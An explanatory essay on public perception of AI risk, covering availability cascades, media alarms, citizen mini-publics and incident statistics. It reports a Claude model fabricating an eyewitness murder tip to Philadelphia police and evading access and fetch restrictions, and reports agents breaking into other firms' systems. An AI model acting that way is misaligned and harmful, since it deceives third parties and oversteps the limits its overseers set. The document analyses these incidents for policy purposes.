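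Politicians make similar mistakes. In surveys of 3,765 American politicians, Broockman and Skovron (2018) found that those in state politics greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies, probably partly because Republicans were more likely than others to contact their legislators. A legislator who gets 1,000 angry calls after a story about AI has heard from perhaps one constituent in 700, and treating the callers as typical would be another case of selection neglect. Better information can help. When Butler and Nickerson gave a random half of New Mexico's House members a poll of their own districts on a spending proposal, those members voted more in line with their constituents' opinions.

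### Availability cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe how a whole society can come to believe in an exaggerated danger. Somebody expresses alarm, others repeat it, and the repetition makes the danger easier to recall and so more believable, which leads more people to repeat it.

Part of the process is informational, because people treat each other's conclusions as evidence. Suppose a town's residents meet to decide whether an AI tutor is harming children. Each has one piece of private evidence, which points to the right answer 60% of the time. They speak in turn and hear each other's conclusions but not the evidence. If the first two speakers agree, the third should agree with them, even if their own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that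 is in the same position, so the rest of the meeting is unanimous. If the first two disagree, their views cancel out, and the next two speakers are in the same position as the first two were.

Both speakers in a pair are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both are wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The town therefore ends up agreeing on the wrong answer 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 31% of the time. If 100 residents had written down what their own evidence suggested before anybody spoke, the majority would have been wrong only about 2% of the time.

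The other part is reputational, because people who doubt the danger may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Their silence makes the alarm look more widely shared than it is. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start or feed such a process "availability entrepreneurs". Campaigners can do this, and so can companies that would gain from a rule against their competitors.

Kuran and Sunstein's best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old chemical dump. Residents' alarm in the late 1970s led to evacuations, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up such sites. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the evidence of serious harm to residents' health remained weak. But earlier law had neglected old dumps, and people can reasonably object to living beside one before anyone has measured its effects on health. Kuran and Sunstein accept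 that cascades sometimes draw attention to real problems. They would mostly protect regulators from sudden public pressure, for example with cost-benefit analysis and scientific review, and would give the public a single place to compare risks.

### News as a burglar alarm

The political scientist John Zaller takes a more favourable view of vivid stories in *A New Standard of News Quality* (2003). He argues that most citizens will never follow policy closely and shouldn't be expected to. He thinks they can manage if the news works like a burglar alarm, quiet most of the time and loud when something needs their attention. On this view, a dramatic story about one AI failure can be useful even if such failures are rare.

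Lance Bennett replied in the same year that the alarm "just keeps ringing". The press sounds it over many trivial matters, and people learn to ignore it. Bennett also pointed out that the press sometimes fails to sound it when there is a real problem.

The harm false alarms do depends on how people respond to them. Suppose 5 of 100 possible AI problems are serious, and news outlets raise an alarm about 80% of the serious ones and 20% of the others. There will be 4 true alarms and 19 false ones, so only about one in six will be true. If each alarm leads a committee to spend a day looking at the data, finding four serious problems will take only 23 days of work. But if each alarm leads directly to a law, most of the laws will address problems that aren't serious.

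### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model that Anthropic released in 2025, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

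The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic made the case public on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company also reported that Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

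Many headlines were about the murder tip. Running commands on somebody else's server may be the more worrying ability, but it is harder to picture than a false eyewitness account. Outlets also emphasized different facts about the tip. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (Sinkewicz, 2026) led with the fabrication, while a local television station put the harmless outcome in its headline, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026). Both headlines are accurate, but if a person saw only one, their idea of how much harm the model had done would probably depend on which one it was.

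Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) called the incident the "latest example" of AI models acting in unintended ways and mentioned critics' calls for more regulation. This gives readers some context, but a list of examples can't show whether such behaviour is becoming more common. Counts can also be misread. The headline of Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) uses the same number as Anthropic's report, but Anthropic was counting categories of behaviour, and a category can contain more than one case.

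### What the political response was about

Much of the political pressure on Anthropic came before anybody outside the company knew about the tip. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. On 10 August, 29 members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic to demand explanations, and they called for hearings (Rozen, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). Both companies had replied by 2 September, but Representative Greg Casar, who helped lead the effort, thought neither had been open enough (Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

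The White House acted on the day Anthropic published its report. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) linked the new reporting requirement to the incidents involving government systems as a group, not to the tip alone. The article appeared less than seven hours after Anthropic's report and before the Fox Business and local television stories. Anthropic had also briefed the White House directly. Public alarm about the tip therefore probably did not cause the requirement, though officials may well have expected the story to attract attention.

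The tip had more direct local effects. Police officials met Anthropic's representatives, as Rosenberg (2026) reported in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*. Anthropic cut off web access in all its internal tests and said it was changing how it trained its models. If this was a burglar alarm in Zaller's sense, Anthropic's own review raised it and press coverage brought it more attention.

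### What one incident can show about frequency

The tip shows that a model can send false information to the police when its instructions don't rule it out, and that the developer and the police may both fail to notice for months. Similar messages could therefore be unread in other spam folders. But the tip doesn't show how often this happens, whether it is becoming more common, or whether newer models do it in ordinary use.

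Even if the number of tasks were known, the rate of false tips would still be very uncertain. If the model had carried out 100,000 web tasks and sent one false tip, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 4 million.

Anthropic did publish denominators for its more serious incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches of transcripts, the records of what a model did. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of another model, Claude Mythos 5, produced a much higher figure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses those tests.

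| What researchers counted | Incidents | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access, first search of cybersecurity tests | 3 | 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Unauthorised access, wider search, only transcripts with signs of internet access | 4 | 9.2 million transcripts | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Unauthorised access, wider search, all transcripts | 4 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
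| Actions beyond the scope of the UK test | 9 | 43 test runs | 1 in 5 |

The first and third rows count nearly the same incidents, but the rate in the third is about 2,500 times lower because most of the added transcripts gave Claude little or no opportunity to break into anything. A company could quote the third row to reassure people, and a campaigner could quote the fourth to alarm them. The fourth row comes from a cybersecurity exercise in which the testers had given the model internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. It is good evidence of how the model behaves under those conditions, but not in everyday use. Because there were only 43 runs, even the rate under those conditions could easily be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

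### Overreaction, slow change and dismissal

Dramatic incidents can lead people to accept a larger danger to avoid a smaller one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,600 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. An AI rule could likewise prevent one harm and cause another. Banning AI models from submitting web forms would prevent false tips but would also stop them from helping a disabled person apply for benefits.

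Another worry is that news about AI follows product launches and so misses cumulative change. Suppose an office has AI make another 2% of its decisions after each new release. No single increase is worth a story, but after 20 releases AI makes 40% of the decisions, and the staff may no longer know how to make them. A legislature that acts only after incidents might never discuss this change, since it causes none. People with this worry want more public attention to AI, but focused on gradual change rather than individual events.

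Talk of "distortion" can also become a way to dismiss people. A company could answer every complaint about its models by saying that failures are extremely rare. But if the models handled a billion tasks a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen 1,000 times a day. Some objections also don't depend on frequency. The Philadelphia police objected to a false tip and a slow report, and both objections would be reasonable even if neither problem happened again.

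Policy preferences depend on values as well as facts, and correcting people's beliefs about crime has mostly not changed their views on punishment. Anyone who claims that the public has distorted beliefs about AI should therefore be able to name the belief and the figure that contradicts it. The best-supported such claim is that people underestimate how fast AI is improving, and that is no reason to ignore their concern.

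### Mini-publics on AI

A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen roughly at random, who learn about an issue and discuss it before giving a view. In a deliberative poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a large sample answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers the same questionnaire again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, lasts longer and writes recommendations. Several organisations have used these or related methods on questions about AI since 2023.

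| Process | Participants | Information and discussion | Connection to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum with Stanford, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Briefing, small groups and expert panels | Advice to Meta on its chatbots |
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 people | Several days of public events and talks with experts | Recommendations during the week of the government's AI Safety Summit |
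| Collective Constitutional AI, United States, 2023 | About 1,000 people | Online proposals and votes, with no group discussion | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people | Three weekends with experts | Recommendations during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council |

By the end of Meta's forum, majorities in all four countries thought chatbots could use a person's past conversations to improve their answers, provided the person knew. A deliberative poll can measure how such opinions change between the two questionnaires, but a change of opinion isn't necessarily a gain in accuracy. To detect such a gain, the organisers would also have to ask factual questions, such as how often chatbots give harmful answers.

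Small panels can miss minority views. If 10% of the public holds some view, a purely random panel of 11 has a 31% chance of including nobody who holds it, compared with 0.2% for a panel of 60. Organisers reduce this problem by balancing the panel for age, education and sometimes opinion. But people who accept an invitation to discuss AI for three weekends are probably more interested in it than those who decline, and organisers can't easily correct for that.

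Of these processes, Collective Constitutional AI had the closest link to a decision, though it involved the least deliberation. Participants proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the rules that won broad support. That model showed less social bias than a comparison model and did about equally well on other tests. But it was a research model, and Anthropic kept control over what to do with it. The Belgian panel finished in April 2024, a month after the European Parliament had approved the EU's AI Act, too late to influence the Act's main text.

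Mini-publics also inform only their participants unless others hear the results. Oregon has tried to solve this by sending voters a page of findings from a citizens' panel before a referendum. In 2010, a panel of 24 people examined a proposal for longer prison sentences, and 21 opposed it. John Gastil and colleagues found in an experiment that reading the panel's page made voters better informed and much less likely to support the proposal. The proposal still passed, partly because many voters never read the page. The page may have changed policy views, where crime statistics did not, because it explained what the proposal would do and cost.

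### Who writes the briefing

Like the news, a briefing includes only some of the available information, and participants may trust it more. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something as bad. A briefing could accurately report that the median answer to one version of the question was 5%, or that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more. Experts would probably seem calmer to participants who read only the first statement than to those who read only the second.

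Showing the whole range of answers would be better than either. Participants also need to know why experts disagree, because some disagreements are about facts that a test could settle and others are about how much risk is acceptable. A briefing on the Philadelphia tip could separate these by stating what the model did, what is still unknown about how often this happens, and what different experts would do about it.

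Giving equal space to two experts can also mislead people if nearly everyone in the field agrees with one of them. But leaving out the minority view would be risky in coverage of AI, since most experts underestimated its recent progress. One solution is to state how many experts hold each view and still let each side present its best argument.

The organiser's interests also matter. Meta sells products that use the chatbots its forum discussed, and it chose which questions to ask. Deliberative polls usually have an advisory committee with varied views that checks the briefing for balance. The committee can catch a slanted sentence, but it may not be able to add a question the sponsor would rather avoid, such as whether to release a product at all. Letting participants request witnesses and propose questions would give the sponsor less control.

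### AI as a mediator

Deliberation is expensive, and AI could let far more people take part. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 participants in Britain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement with the best predicted support, the members criticised it, and the system revised it.

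Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups became less divided. The human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to do well, so the study doesn't show that the AI would outperform a professional mediator.

The researchers also didn't design the mediator to check facts, so, like bridging-based ranking, it can favour a misperception that most of the group shares. Connecting the mediator to reliable statistics could help, but whoever chose the statistics would then have some influence over the outcome.

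A single agreed statement can also hide disagreements that legislators need to know about. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues used a language model to write five statements that together represented people's views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. In a test with 100 Americans, 93 said one of the five captured their view mostly or perfectly. Legislators could use such a set to see where people differ. If the system also counted how many people each statement represents, they would not have to guess from phone calls how common each view is.

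AI can also play a smaller part. The platform that Stanford used for Meta's forum manages the queue of speakers and encourages quiet participants to talk. It has less power over the group's conclusion than an AI mediator that drafts the group's statement. When the discussion is about AI policy, people may reasonably object to a mediator made by a company that the policy would regulate.

### Indicators with denominators

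Voters, panels and legislators could learn more from a dramatic AI incident if they could compare it with regular figures on AI. Crime rates are published yearly, but most public figures on AI incidents are counts of news reports. Useful indicators would include a definition of what is being counted and the total it is drawn from.

| Subject | What to count | Out of | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|---|
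| Capability | Tasks that the best models complete | All tasks in a fixed set that developers can't see | How long a skilled person takes, and what the AI costs |
| Incidents | Confirmed harmful actions at each level of severity | Tasks in which AI had access to real systems | How many records somebody searched, and how well |
| Use | People who relied on AI for a medical or legal decision | Everyone who made such a decision | The exact survey question |

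The last column matters most for incidents, because the number found depends on how hard somebody looks. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four break-ins because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. A developer could measure this problem by hiding known examples in its records:

estimated incidents = incidents found / share of hidden examples found

If a search of 10 million records finds 8 real incidents and 80 of 100 hidden examples, the best estimate is 10 incidents, or one per million records. If next year's search of the same number of records finds 9 real incidents and 90 of the 100 hidden examples, the estimate is still 10, and the count rose only because the search improved.

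Aviation uses separate systems for understanding failures and measuring how common they are. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, and warns that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is. Rates come from official accident investigations and flight records. Anthropic's account of the Philadelphia tip resembles a near-miss report. It helps identify which instruction was missing, but it can't show how often such failures happen.

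Governments have begun to require incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large AI developers report critical safety incidents to the state, which must publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. The law doesn't require figures on how much the AI systems are used, so nobody could calculate an incident rate from the summaries alone.

Publishing incident counts for each company could discourage developers from looking for incidents. A company that searched 481 million transcripts would report more incidents than one that searched none, so the second would look safer to anyone who read only the totals. Independent auditors could reduce this incentive by searching a random sample of every developer's records in the same way.
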